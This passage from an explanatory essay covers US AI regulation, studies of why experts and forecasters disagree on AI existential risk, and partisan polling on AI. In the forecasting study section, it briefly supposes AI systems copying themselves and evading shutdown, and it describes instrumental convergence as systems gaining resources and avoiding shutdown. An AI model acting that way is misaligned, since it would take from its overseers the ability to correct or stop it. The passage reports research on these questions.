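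A law does not settle what an auditor should measure. Without an agreed test for whether a company can contain its agents, an auditor can check that the company followed its own safety plan but not whether the plan was any good. State AI laws also face court challenges from a Justice Department task force that Trump ordered in December 2025. His supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small developers most. That is a fair argument for a federal law, but a weaker one for having no binding rules at all.

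### Why people disagree, and whether the split follows party

To find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not to discuss the subject for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Misunderstanding explained little of the gap, since each side could describe the other's arguments. Neither side expected events before 2030 to settle the disagreement. The most informative question they found was whether testers would soon discover that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, but even the answer to that would have closed only a small part of the gap.

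The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics thought there was about a 30% chance that AI would lead to some very bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the worried group thought the chance was about 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast change would come. The sceptics expected it to be slow and wanted strong evidence before predicting something unprecedented.

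Familiarity with the arguments also seems to matter. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people might be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The experts who worried least knew the least about such ideas. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

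Republicans and Democrats in the American public were about equally worried about AI in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But 54% of Republicans were confident that the United States would regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Trump was already president, so this gap may reflect opinions about him more than opinions about AI. Members of both parties in Congress also agreed in mid-2026, when a House committee unanimously approved the bill on the testing centre.

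This could change quickly, because a president who calls a danger a hoax gives his supporters and opponents a reason to judge the evidence by party, as many of Kahan's subjects did with gun control. In a University of Massachusetts poll, 23% of Americans thought Trump had handled AI well and 57% thought poorly of his handling. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have already accused the administration of deferring too much to technology companies.
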